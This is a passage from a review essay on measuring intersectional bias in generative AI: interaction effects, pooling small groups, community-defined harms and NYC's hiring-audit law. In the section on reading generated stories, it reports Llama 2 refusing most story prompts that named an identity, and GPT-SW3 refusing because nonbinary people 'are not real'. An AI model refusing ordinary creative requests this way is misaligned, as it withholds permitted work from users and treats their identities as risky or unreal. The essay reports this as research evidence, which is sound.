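The same confusion affects general measures of fairness, according to Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025). They use legal and social theory to define four forms of discrimination:

- Single-axis discrimination depends on one attribute.
- Multiple discrimination depends on two or more attributes whose effects simply add.
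- Intersectional discrimination consists of an interaction with no main effects.
- Compounded discrimination includes both main effects and an interaction.

The distinction matters in court because a victim of multiple discrimination can complain about each attribute separately, while someone harmed only by the combination may meet the same obstacle as the plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid*. Kanubala and Valera cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, which they read as a case where age and sexual orientation together caused a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone.

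The researchers simulated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions, one without bias and one for each form of discrimination. They then calculated four measures, including Kearns and colleagues' weighted disparity and a version of differential fairness. All four were near zero without bias. They were higher for multiple than for intersectional discrimination, and highest for compounded discrimination. When the researchers varied the strength of the bias, the measures rose with both additive effects and interactions.

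The last result is the most important because an auditor who sees only a high score can't tell which kind of bias produced it. The ranking of the datasets is weaker evidence that the measures respond less to interactions, because it depends on how much bias the researchers put into each dataset.

Their intersectional dataset also fails to meet their own definition. The added bias affects only Black women, but Black women belong to both larger groups, so the averages for women and for Black people also change. The main effects are zero only if another group's treatment offsets the harm, as in the earlier table where white men fared as badly as Black women. Under this definition, a lender that mistreated only Black women would be classed as practicing compounded rather than purely intersectional discrimination. The purely intersectional category therefore excludes many of the cases that motivated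 the idea.

### Harms that only add up

Critics object that harms that only add together are still harms. In the example that opened this section, the model portrays Black women as subordinate twice as often as it does white men, with no interaction between race and gender. An audit that reported only interactions would show no harm to the group treated worst.

Rahul and colleagues describe their flags as candidates for closer scrutiny and say that an audit has to judge harm separately. An interaction can even be flattering, as with the higher conscientiousness that models attributed to poor Dalits. It makes sense to report a group's rate and its interaction side by side, because the rate shows how badly the model treats the group and the interaction shows whether the separate biases account for that treatment.

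The argument about remedies has a weakness too, because it holds only if a developer can remove each bias equally for everyone. Suppose a developer trains the model on new stories about women in senior roles, and most of those women are white. The training may help white women more than Black women, which would create a new interaction. The developer would still have to measure the combination of race and gender after the fix.

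For small groups, the amount of data is a further difficulty. Suppose each of four cells has *n* stories and a rate near *p*. The standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for the gap between women and men, and

√(4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for the interaction from the four-part formula.

With 200 stories per cell and a rate of 20%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for the overall gender gap and 5.7 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the gender gap would take four times as many stories. An auditor who finds no interaction for a small group may have too little data, as was the case for caste and class in the main IndiPersona dataset.

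### The choice of scale

Whether a harm exceeds the sum of its parts also depends on the scale. Suppose a model makes 10% of characters subordinate when they have neither of two attributes, 20% when they have only the first, and 30% when they have only the second. Three common scales give different predictions for characters with both.

| Scale | How the effects combine | Predicted rate with both attributes |
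|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 + 10 + 20 | 40% |
| Odds | (1/9) × 2.25 × 3.86 | 49% |
| Ratios | 10 × 2 × 3 | 60% |

If the actual rate is 40%, the effects add up exactly in percentage points, but the rate is well below what multiplying them predicts. If it is 50%, three auditors could all calculate correctly and still disagree, with one reporting that the harm exceeds the sum of its parts, another that the attributes barely interact, and a third that they partly cancel out.

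Among the methods already described, Kearns and colleagues' audit uses differences in points, while differential fairness uses ratios. Kanubala and Valera define interaction in points, but their simulated bias changes a hidden score, which a cutoff then turns into a yes or a no. As with rounding, effects that add up in the hidden score may not necessarily add up in the final rates. Their dataset for multiple discrimination may therefore contain an unintended interaction in points.

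There is a good case for using percentage points to measure how much harm a model does, because each extra point means one more subordinate character per hundred, whatever the starting rate. But no scale is obviously right for describing how the biases combine inside the model.

Every scale based on points also misleads near its limits. In *ABLEIST*, five of the eight harms appeared in nearly all conversations once a candidate had a disability, so gender and caste could hardly raise them further. An additive prediction could then exceed 100%, and the shortfall from that prediction would make a severe bias look as if it were cancelling another.

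Some interactions do not depend on the scale, so the auditor does not have to defend a choice of one. In the earlier table, the rate was 20 points higher for Black women than for other women, but 20 points lower for Black men than for other men. Those effects stay opposite on any scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones. The résumé scores that Guilbeault and colleagues collected are a real example, because the gender gap reversed with age.

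## The view that a grid of attributes misses the harm

The four views so far disagree about which figure to calculate, but all of them sort people into groups and compare the groups' figures. Many scholars of intersectionality think these comparisons miss their main concern, which is who holds power and which institutions maintain it. In *Intersectionality* (2020), the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge define intersectionality as the study of how "intersecting power relations" shape societies and everyday life. They regard race, class and gender as "mutually shaping", which makes it hard to treat each as a separate column in a table.

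Suppose an audit finds that a model makes older Native American women subordinate in 40% of stories. The auditors cannot tell from that figure why this happens. The cause might be old novels in the training data, or a company's decision about which complaints to act on. They also cannot tell how the stories affect the women and employers who read them. Two groups can have the same rate for different reasons. In the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, Priya was often a junior employee and Inuit characters were nearly always sick patients, but a subordination rate counts both stereotypes the same way.

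### Three ways to treat categories

In *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005), the sociologist Leslie McCall sorts research on the subject into three approaches by how each treats social categories.

- The anticategorical approach rejects fixed categories. Its supporters think that social life is too complex for them, and that drawing a line around a group leads to exclusion and then to inequality.
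- The intracategorical approach studies one neglected group closely, often through personal narratives or fieldwork. Researchers use categories to find the group, then look at how much its members differ.
- The intercategorical approach adopts existing categories provisionally and compares all the groups they define, in order to document inequality between them.

Quantitative audits take the intercategorical approach, as McCall does. She recommends interaction effects and multilevel models, which supporters of interaction tests and of pooling also use. She treats complex differences between groups as a hypothesis to test, so a researcher may find that broad categories describe an inequality well enough.

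But McCall's research goes further than audits of generative models, which usually stop at comparing groups. She compared wages across American cities in 1989. The gap between men and women was larger than the urban average in Detroit and smaller in Dallas, but among college graduates the pattern reversed. McCall linked these patterns to the local economies, such as Detroit's unionised and declining industry, and to remedies. She thought affirmative action suited places like Detroit, while campaigns for a higher minimum wage might suit places like Dallas.

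Critics of the grid don't have to reject categories altogether. McCall quotes a 1991 article in which Crenshaw calls it "more fruitful" to recognise that identity politics happens where categories intersect than to challenge all talk of categories.

### What fairness papers leave out

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined how AI researchers use the idea of intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning" and reviewed 30 papers from AI conferences, journals and books. They assessed the papers on six themes from Collins and Bilge's book, with three or four questions for each theme, such as whether the researchers comment on their own power in the work. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if they found an answer in it to at least one of that theme's questions, even an implicit one.

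| Theme | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|
| Complexity, such as considering combined categories | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality, or how groups and social structures are connected | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

Most of the 30 papers reduced intersectionality to equalising some measure across more groups. Only 7% answered three or more of the questions on relationality. Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% engaged with power, compared with 25% of the other eight, though a paper could meet this standard just by mentioning power.

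Ovalle and colleagues criticize some of the methods described earlier, including Foulds and colleagues' pooling method, which uses data on groups such as white women and Black men to improve estimates for Black women. The reviewers accept statistical methods in principle, but they object when researchers don't state the social assumptions behind using some groups' data to estimate results for another. They also object to predictions of reoffending as a test case, because they think even a fair prediction would serve an unjust system of policing and punishment. An audit that compares cells cannot detect the problem they describe, since every cell could have the same error rate.

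The review records what papers discuss, not whether their measurements are sound, and few of the 30 papers concern generative models. But a newer review, *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), suggests the same conclusion. In it, researchers were much less likely than the media to propose outside limits on the technology. Of 91 scholarly studies, 78 recommended reform, five regulation and three resistance. Of 28 media sources, 13 recommended regulation and six resistance.

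Some work explains bias in terms of power. Ulnicane (2024), in *Intersectionality in Artificial Intelligence*, analyses four prominent reports that describe a vicious circle in which a largely white and male group of developers and founders builds its own biases into AI products. The reports call for changes in culture and influence, as well as in the number of women and minorities employed.

### Reading the stories

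Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, looked for harms by reading what models wrote. They used Meta's Llama 2 for English and AI Sweden's GPT-SW3 for Swedish, both released in 2023 and now long out of date. Their prompts combined 51 situations, such as going shopping, with 41 descriptions of a person, such as "a Muslim woman" or "a trans Christian". Other prompts described the person only as "someone" or "a person".

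A statistical program then picked out the 25 stories in each language most associated with women, with men and with nonbinary people. The researchers read these stories to see how they described people and bodies, which narratives recurred, and which stereotypes appeared.

The researchers found that both models defaulted to dominant identities. When the prompt left identity open, GPT-SW3 tended to write about men and Llama 2 about women, but the characters were usually white, straight, Christian and not transgender. The stories seldom stated these identities, so a program that counted identity words would have found little. The researchers inferred them from details such as weddings with a bride in a white dress, and from names, of which Sarah and John were by far the most common in both languages.

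In the English stories, trans women worried about harassment and acceptance, while other women worried about things like work presentations. The stories often described trans women's appearance but rarely other women's. An audit that coded only whether a character was anxious would have given both groups similar scores.

Llama 2 also refused 3.9% of prompts that left identity open and 55.4% of those that specified one, usually with an explanation about safety or respect. An audit of the stories alone would miss these refusals, and a search for offensive words would count them as harmless. Devinney and colleagues argue that the refusals are themselves a harm, because they imply that identity is a risky subject and that a user who asks about it has done something wrong. In one reply, GPT-SW3 refused to write about nonbinary people because "they are not real".

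Comparing refusal rates between cells could mislead an auditor. Llama 2 refused 9.8% of prompts about "a man" but 92.2% of those about "a white Christian". When prompts combined race with gender, the model refused most often for the dominant groups, so a grid would rank white men among the worst treated. Devinney and colleagues suggest that the model refused these prompts because people rarely specify that a man is white, so mentioning it marks the prompt as being about identity, a subject that the model's training discouraged.

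They found a further problem in a separate set of 2,700 Swedish stories about Black, white and Arab characters. In 64% of the violent stories with a white main character, the text identified the opponent as Black. This stereotype harms Black people but appears in stories about white people, so an audit that sorted stories by main character would record the harm in the wrong cell.

Once someone has noticed one of these patterns, an auditor could count it. The argument for close reading is that few auditors would have listed the patterns in advance.

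### When the group defines the harm

People from the group concerned may notice harms that outside readers miss, including some that leave no trace in the final output. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling programme in Pittsburgh in early 2025, where ten Black girls aged 10 to 12 made characters with ChatGPT. One girl asked for a rock star with "light skin", a common term among Black Americans for a lighter-complexioned Black person, and the tool drew a white girl. Asking for "light chocolate skin" fixed this, but the character turned white again when she asked for a full-body picture. She finally got what she wanted by asking for "an African girl". Another participant asked for darker skin more than six times. An auditor who saw only the finished pictures would count two Black characters and miss the repeated requests it took to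 get them.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tries to turn a community's own judgement into an automatic measure. The researchers worked with three organisations, which represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. The method had four steps:

1. Each organisation put together 400 photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear, with descriptions and themes such as education and employment.
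2. The researchers used 100 of the descriptions as prompts for three image generators, which produced 300 images per community.
3. A designated leader from each community rated images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).
4. The researchers trained a separate AI model for each community to predict its leader's ratings.

The organisations' standards reflected their social circumstances. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted images to show braille displays correctly, and also to show blind students in education and careers. Such images counter a common belief in Kenya that educating blind children matters little because they have few job prospects.

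The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per community. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The scorers reached 0.22 for the Kenyan organisation for vision impairments, 0.35 for the Kenyan organisation for short stature and 0.50 for the American one. The same AI model without the training scored about zero, and CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches its prompt, scored between 0.02 and 0.13.

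A τ of 0.22 is still weak. If there are no ties, it means the scorer put 61% of image pairs in the same order as the leader, while guessing would get 50%. The best existing measure did worse than the scorers in all three communities, but not by a statistically significant margin. The scorers were more clearly useful as filters, letting through 20% to 50% of the images that leaders had rated as poor and 69% to 90% of those rated as good.

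Each scorer depends on one person's ratings, and the leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments agreed only moderately with their own earlier ratings. The researchers also removed images with deformed bodies to spare the leaders from seeing them, so the scorers may not detect the worst harms.

Other projects involve more people and treat them as individuals. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues held hour-long workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants explained how images should and should not show objects such as guide canes and saris, and the researchers turned their answers into scoring rules. Community members refined a definition of erasure, or omission, for *Validating and Refining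 Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026). The organisers of the *Going PLACES* workshops gave participants examples of each harm but encouraged them to broaden the definitions.

People don't always agree about what is harmful. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to AI companions with an assigned race and interviewed 12 people who use companions. In all three models tested, Asian male companions scored as more submissive than white ones. But the interviewees disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypical, and some disliked overt signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive answers. Making every companion behave identically could erase cultural differences, so it would not solve the problem.

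Engelmann and Susser warn that participation can give a few people authority over how everyone in a group should appear, and put pressure on the others to conform. Researchers must also decide whether to average conflicting judgements, weight them or keep them separate, and each choice favours some members' views. The risk is greatest for people who belong to several small groups. If men lead an organisation for disabled people, it may overlook disabled women in its ratings, much as courts overlooked Black women in the cases Crenshaw described.

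### Why auditors still need rates

Defenders of measurement reply that close reading cannot show how often a harm occurs. Devinney and colleagues read the stories that their program associated most strongly with each gender, so these stories do not represent the models' output as a whole. Of the 25 English stories linked to nonbinary people, only five had a named main character described as nonbinary or trans. Even in a random sample, five out of 25 would be compatible with a true share from 7% to 41%. The researchers also caution that some gender associations in the English stories may be spurious, because the program grouped the stories differently each time they ran it.

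Reading a few dozen stories also can't show whether a new model is better. Suppose 30% of an old model's stories about trans women centre on fear of rejection, and 20% of a new model's do. An auditor would need about 290 stories from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

McCall defends quantitative work against scholars who associate it with positivism, the belief that neutral observation is the only basis for knowledge. A researcher can compare groups while accepting that society created the categories and keeps changing them. Ovalle and colleagues also say they don't reject comparisons between subgroups. Without some categories, an auditor could not show that a model treats one group worse than another.

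### From reading to counting

The work on Llama 2's refusals combined both methods. The researchers noticed that many replies used similar language about safety, so they wrote a simple program to recognise refusals. They checked it against 200 replies that people had labelled, found that it was 95% accurate, and used it to calculate a refusal rate for each identity. Auditors could apply the same approach to other harms:

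1. Readers, including members of the group, study a random sample of outputs and describe any harm they see.
2. They write a definition of each harm, with borderline examples, and record where they disagree.
3. Several people use the definition to label new outputs independently, and revise it if their labels often differ.
4. People, or a program that they have checked, label a fresh random sample, and the auditor calculates a rate for each group.
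5. Readers examine some of the outputs in which the coding found nothing, in case the definition is too narrow.

The fourth step needs a fresh sample because a pattern that stood out in the first sample may have been common there by chance. The same problem arises in a search for the worst-treated group.

In their study of hiring conversations, Phutane and colleagues also moved from hand labels to automatic coding. The coding showed that the models treated disabled Dalit candidates as tokens of diversity more often than disabled Brahmin candidates. The difference was small enough that someone reading a handful of conversations could easily have missed it.

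## Does pooling hide harm to the smallest groups?

An auditor who counts harms cell by cell must decide what to report for cells with little data. Partial pooling lowers the average error across cells by moving unusual results toward typical ones. But a cell with an unusually bad result may be the one the audit is meant to find. Critics of pooling think this disqualifies it. Its supporters reply that most unusual results in small cells are noise, so reporting them without pooling would fill the audit with false alarms and protect no one.

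### What pooling trades away

Herlihy and colleagues describe the trade by splitting an estimate's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

A direct estimate is right on average, so it has no statistical bias, but its variance is large in a small cell. Pooling adds some bias but usually lowers the total error, because it reduces variance by more.

Whether it falls for a particular cell depends on *d*, the gap between the cell's true rate and its additive prediction. With weight *g* on the cell's own data, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of (1 − *g*)²*d*² + *g*²*V*, while the direct estimate's is *V*. Substituting *A*/(*A* + *V*) for *g* shows that pooling is more accurate whenever

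*d*² < *V* + 2*A*.

In the running example, with eight stories per cell, *V* is 0.02 and *A* is 0.0025, so pooling improves the estimate for any cell whose true rate is within about 16 percentage points of its prediction. If the cell effects follow a bell curve, only about four of the 2,592 cells fall outside that range. Pooling does not help those four, which may include the worst-treated group in the audit.

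Suppose the true rate for older Native American women is 50% and the additive prediction is 24%. With eight stories, the direct estimate is typically off by 18 points and the pooled estimate by 23. The direct estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the pooled estimate is nearly always too low, so it understates the harm to the group.

### An alarm line at 40%

Suppose the auditor flags any cell with an estimated subordinate rate above 40%. If four of the eight stories about older Native American women make the character subordinate, the auditor would flag the cell using the direct estimate of 50% but not using the pooled estimate of 27%.

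If the direct estimate stays at 50% as the auditor collects more stories, the pooled estimate rises toward 50% but doesn't cross the alarm threshold until there are 103 stories. In a cell with fewer than 18 stories, no result can set off the alarm. Even if the model made the character subordinate in all eight stories, the pooled estimate would be only 32%.

Direct estimates have the opposite problem, because they can raise false alarms in small cells. In a cell of eight stories, four subordinate characters are enough to trigger an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is 6% if the true rate is 20%, 10% if it is 24%, and 19% if it is 30%.

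Direct estimates also miss real harm. If the true rate is 50%, there is a 36% chance that fewer than four of the eight characters are subordinate. Suppose that one cell in a hundred has a true rate of 50% and all the others have 24%. On the full grid, the auditor would get about 274 alarms, only about 17 of them correct, and would miss nine of the 26 harmful cells.

### How rare are extreme cells?

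The pooled estimate of 27% is sensible if the cell effects follow a bell curve with a typical size of 5 points. In that case, the cell, with four subordinate characters in eight stories, would have about a 0.3% chance of a true rate above 40%.

That figure depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption. If one cell in a hundred has a true rate of 50%, as in the last example, the same four stories imply a 3% chance that this cell is one of them. If all eight characters are subordinate, the chance rises to 78%, but the bell-curve model would still estimate a rate of 32%.

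Much of the danger therefore comes from assuming that extreme cells don't exist, rather than from borrowing information. An auditor can replace the bell curve with a distribution that allows occasional large effects. The model will then still pull modest gaps toward the prediction but barely move very large ones. But the auditor has to learn how common large effects are, and cells with eight stories provide little evidence about that.

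### Who has to prove what

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that make the burden of proof explicit. Both require a minimum level of performance, *c*, in every group. If a share *m* of a group's *n* outputs is acceptable, both tests calculate the bounds

*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

The optimist assumes the system is acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a group fails only if its upper bound is below *c*. The pessimist assumes the system is unacceptable until the data show otherwise, so a group passes only if its lower bound is above *c*. The system passes either test only if every group passes it.

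Suppose 80% of a group's 25 outputs are acceptable and the required level is 70%. The bounds are 67% and 93%. The system passes the optimist's test for this group, which uses the upper bound, but fails the pessimist's, which uses the lower. With 100 outputs and the same 80%, the bounds narrow to 73% and 87%, and the system passes both.

Unlike Kearns and colleagues' audit, both tests avoid lowering the standard for small groups, so they meet a requirement that Himmelreich and colleagues call minimal justice. The tests measure only whether each group is treated well enough, so a model could pass while treating groups unequally. If the limit was 40%, for example, a model could pass while making 5% of one group's characters subordinate and 35% of another's.

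The 40% alarm line in the running example is the same as requiring at least 60% of characters not to be subordinate. With eight stories, the four ways of raising an alarm compare as follows.

| What raises the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 50% | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate above 40% | 64% | 10% |
| Pooled estimate above 40% | 0% | 0% |
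| Failing the optimist's test | 14% | 0.3% |
| Failing the pessimist's test | 96% | 61% |

No rule does well in both columns, because eight stories don't contain enough information. With 200 stories, every rule would catch the harmful cell at least 88% of the time and almost never flag the harmless one.

The optimist's test can reward collecting less data. If half of a group's characters are subordinate, the group passes with eight stories but fails once there are 68, so a company that wants to pass has an incentive to stop early. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, but when they simulated extra data collection on standard datasets, the optimist's score tended to rise. However, they also trained the programs on the extra data, which improved the programs. Collecting more stories from a finished model reduces the uncertainty but doesn't change the model.

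The pessimist's test gives companies the better incentive, because they can pass only by producing evidence. But it requires a lot of data on a large grid. Even if a model treats everyone alike, with a true subordinate rate of 20%, about half of the 2,592 cells would fail with eight stories per cell. For a 95% chance of passing in every cell, the company would need roughly 160 stories per cell, or about 415,000 in all.

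The formula also fails for the very smallest groups. If a group has one output and it is acceptable, the estimated sampling error is zero and both bounds are 100%, so the group passes even the pessimist's test. With an exact calculation, the auditor would need at least nine outputs, all acceptable, to rule out a true level below 70% with the usual 95% confidence.

Pooling could defeat the purpose of the pessimist's test. For a cell with four subordinate characters in eight stories, the pooled estimate is 27%, with an upper bound of about 35% under the bell-curve model. The cell would pass even though half of its characters were subordinate. An auditor who wants a company to prove that it treats a small group acceptably should therefore demand proof from that group's own data.

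### Leaving small groups out

Many auditors neither pool small groups nor test them. Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators tend to exclude these groups or merge them into a category such as "other", so evaluations may miss harms to them and nobody tries to fix those harms.

New York City's Local Law 144 allows a form of exclusion. The law covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion, so it concerns allocative harm, but it is a rare example of a law that requires intersectional figures. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation:

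impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, an exception DCWP added after public comments. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms the exception. The employer must still publish the excluded group's size and selection rate, with the auditor's reason for leaving out its ratio.

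In the rule's worked example, the exception allows the auditor to leave out the only one of 14 intersectional impact ratios that falls below 0.8, the threshold in the 80% rule. That ratio is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women who applied, compared with 215 of 412 white men, the group with the highest selection rate. The auditor may omit the women's ratio because they are only 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants.

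There is a statistical case for doing so. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The data are compatible with a true ratio from about 0.35 to 1.3.

Other ways of handling the group would also raise its ratio above 0.8. Two other combinations, Native American men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, are also below 2%. Merging all three gives 33 selected out of 73 and a ratio of 0.87. Partial pooling, with the same *A* as in the running example, gives about 0.82. The pooled figure is still an estimate for Native American women, whereas the merged one describes all three groups combined.

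The exception's larger flaw, which it shares with Kearns and colleagues' audit, is that it depends on a group's share of the data instead of its size. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000. In the rule's other example, with only 168 applicants, the auditor must report a ratio for four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have become the new denominator, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75.

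### What the New York audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 2% exception often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. They also cite an earlier study of 13 audit reports in which 20% of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

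At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, so none would have appeared in an audit by sex alone.

Applicants who did not state their race or sex create a further problem. These applicants were missing from the calculations in 83% of the audits. If *x* applicants are unclassified and a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, the group's true selection rate lies between

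*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The example with 17 Native American women has 250 unclassified applicants, so the women's selection rate could in principle be anything from 3% to 96%. These bounds are extreme because they allow all 250 to belong to one small group. On that assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that unclassified applicants had the same mix of identities as classified ones, the figure fell to 28%. Pooling can't fix this uncertainty, since it deals with sampling error and not with people missing from the count.

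### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP has not set a standard for how much data an audit needs to be statistically significant. Publishing the audit is therefore the law's main safeguard, and it works only if someone checks what employers publish.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when their study appeared in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same material. The staff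 also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached DCWP. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

Enforcement may have become more likely since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. It is unclear whether the agency has fined anyone under Local Law 144, and stricter enforcement would not require auditors to report the ratios that the rule allows them to omit.

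### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test directly whether pooling hides harm by having the model generate 2,000 stories for every cell in a moderate grid and treating the resulting rates as the truth. They could then plant a harm of known size by relabelling stories in a few randomly chosen cells until half of the characters were subordinate. By repeatedly drawing eight stories per cell, they could count how often each method found the planted cells and how often it flagged the others. Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes test did not settle the question, because it compared methods mainly by average error.

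The large sample would also show how often extreme cells occur when none have been planted. The case for ordinary pooling would be strong if cell effects in real models closely followed a bell curve, but if a few cells lay far outside it, auditors would need a model that allows for them.

Even then, the choice of method would depend on what each mistake costs. An auditor should flag a cell when

chance of harm × cost of missing it > chance of no harm × cost of a false alarm.

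Flagging a 3% chance of harm makes sense if missing the harm would be at least about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. In an audit of generated stories, a false alarm may require only a couple of hundred extra stories, so the auditor can accept many. False alarms are worse when people from a small community have to rate each output, or when one might lead an employer to abandon a fair hiring tool.

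Auditors can report more than one figure for each cell. For the older Native American women, a report could give the count (four of eight characters were subordinate), the direct estimate of 50% with its 95% interval of 16% to 84%, and the pooled estimate of 27%. It could also mark cells in what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to show unfairness. When the direct estimate is above the alarm line and the pooled estimate is below it, the auditor should collect more data on that cell before declaring it harmed or safe.

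## Can more generated samples or simulated people replace missing data?

An auditor who needs more data on a small intersectional group can easily have the model under audit write any number of stories about the group, or have a language model answer questions in place of its members. Extra stories help only up to a limit set by the number of different prompts. Simulated people are a much poorer substitute for real ones.

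### How 1,000 stories can be worth 208

Stories from the same prompt resemble each other. Given a prompt about a doctor and a patient, a model may make Samoan characters the patient nearly every time, yet hardly ever make them subordinate when the prompt is about two accountants. An auditor who runs the doctor prompt again learns only about that prompt. Since users write their own prompts, the auditor usually wants a rate that also holds for prompts outside the audit.

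NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Repeated runs can give a precise estimate of accuracy on the fixed set, but the precision of the more general estimate also depends on how many questions the set contains.

Suppose an audit has *m* prompts with *k* stories each, and the outcomes of two stories from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the estimated rate is

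(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

More stories per prompt shrink only the part divided by *k*. The number of independent stories that would give the same precision, called the effective sample size, is

*mk*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With 50 prompts, 20 stories each and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000/4.8, or about 208. As *k* grows, it approaches but never exceeds *m*/ρ, which is 250. For a true rate of 20%, the options compare as follows.

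| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Total stories | Effective sample size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 245 | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Generating ten times as many stories from the same 50 prompts barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 stories over new prompts more than halves it. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on tuning language models, recommends one output per prompt for the same reason.

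A correlation of 0.2 is realistic and may be low. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, collected 840 answers to ten personal dilemmas from three models and found a correlation of 0.27 between answers to the same dilemma. For conclusions about dilemmas in general, those 840 answers provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The test statistic for Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias toward individualist advice was 10.8 when every answer was treated as independent. It was between 3.9 and 6.8 in statistical models that allowed for clustering, which is still strong evidence.

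Other tasks show stronger clustering. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs of one model on one prompt accounted for only 11% to 34% of the total variance, so most of it came from differences between models and prompts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026). The median correlation was 0.74, and unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. Programming problems have right answers, so stories probably vary more from run to run.

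Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories, but each model wrote its 15,000 workplace stories with a dominant and a subordinate character from only 15 prompts. If stories from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, each model's 15,000 would provide at most as much information as 75 independent stories. Priya's 490 subordinate roles are therefore solid evidence about those 15 prompts but weaker evidence about workplace stories in general.

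Generated data can still be useful for small groups. In the earlier calculation, about 140 independent stories per cell were enough to detect a subordinate rate of 40% instead of 20%. If stories from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, an auditor with 28 prompts could not get the equivalent of 140 independent stories, no matter how many were generated. With 35 prompts, the auditor would need 16 stories from each, and with 140 prompts, only one from each. The auditor can use the same 140 prompts for every cell by changing only the identity labels.

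Reusing the same prompts across groups also makes comparisons between them more precise. If a prompt produces many subordinate characters whatever their identity, that effect cancels out of the gap between two groups. Differences between prompts then matter only to the extent that the gap itself changes from prompt to prompt.

### The prompts have to differ

Varying the prompts can change a bias audit's results substantially, even when the number of responses stays the same. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes, using 360 prompt templates that varied the task, the model's assigned role, the perspective, the tone and the wording. They then compared two audits that each used 200 responses per model, one from a single template and the other drawn at random from the whole set. The single-template audit missed the average over all the templates by 10.6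 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the random one. It also put 21% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 5%. The benchmark is the average over the researchers' own templates, so the result doesn't show that either audit would predict bias in real use.

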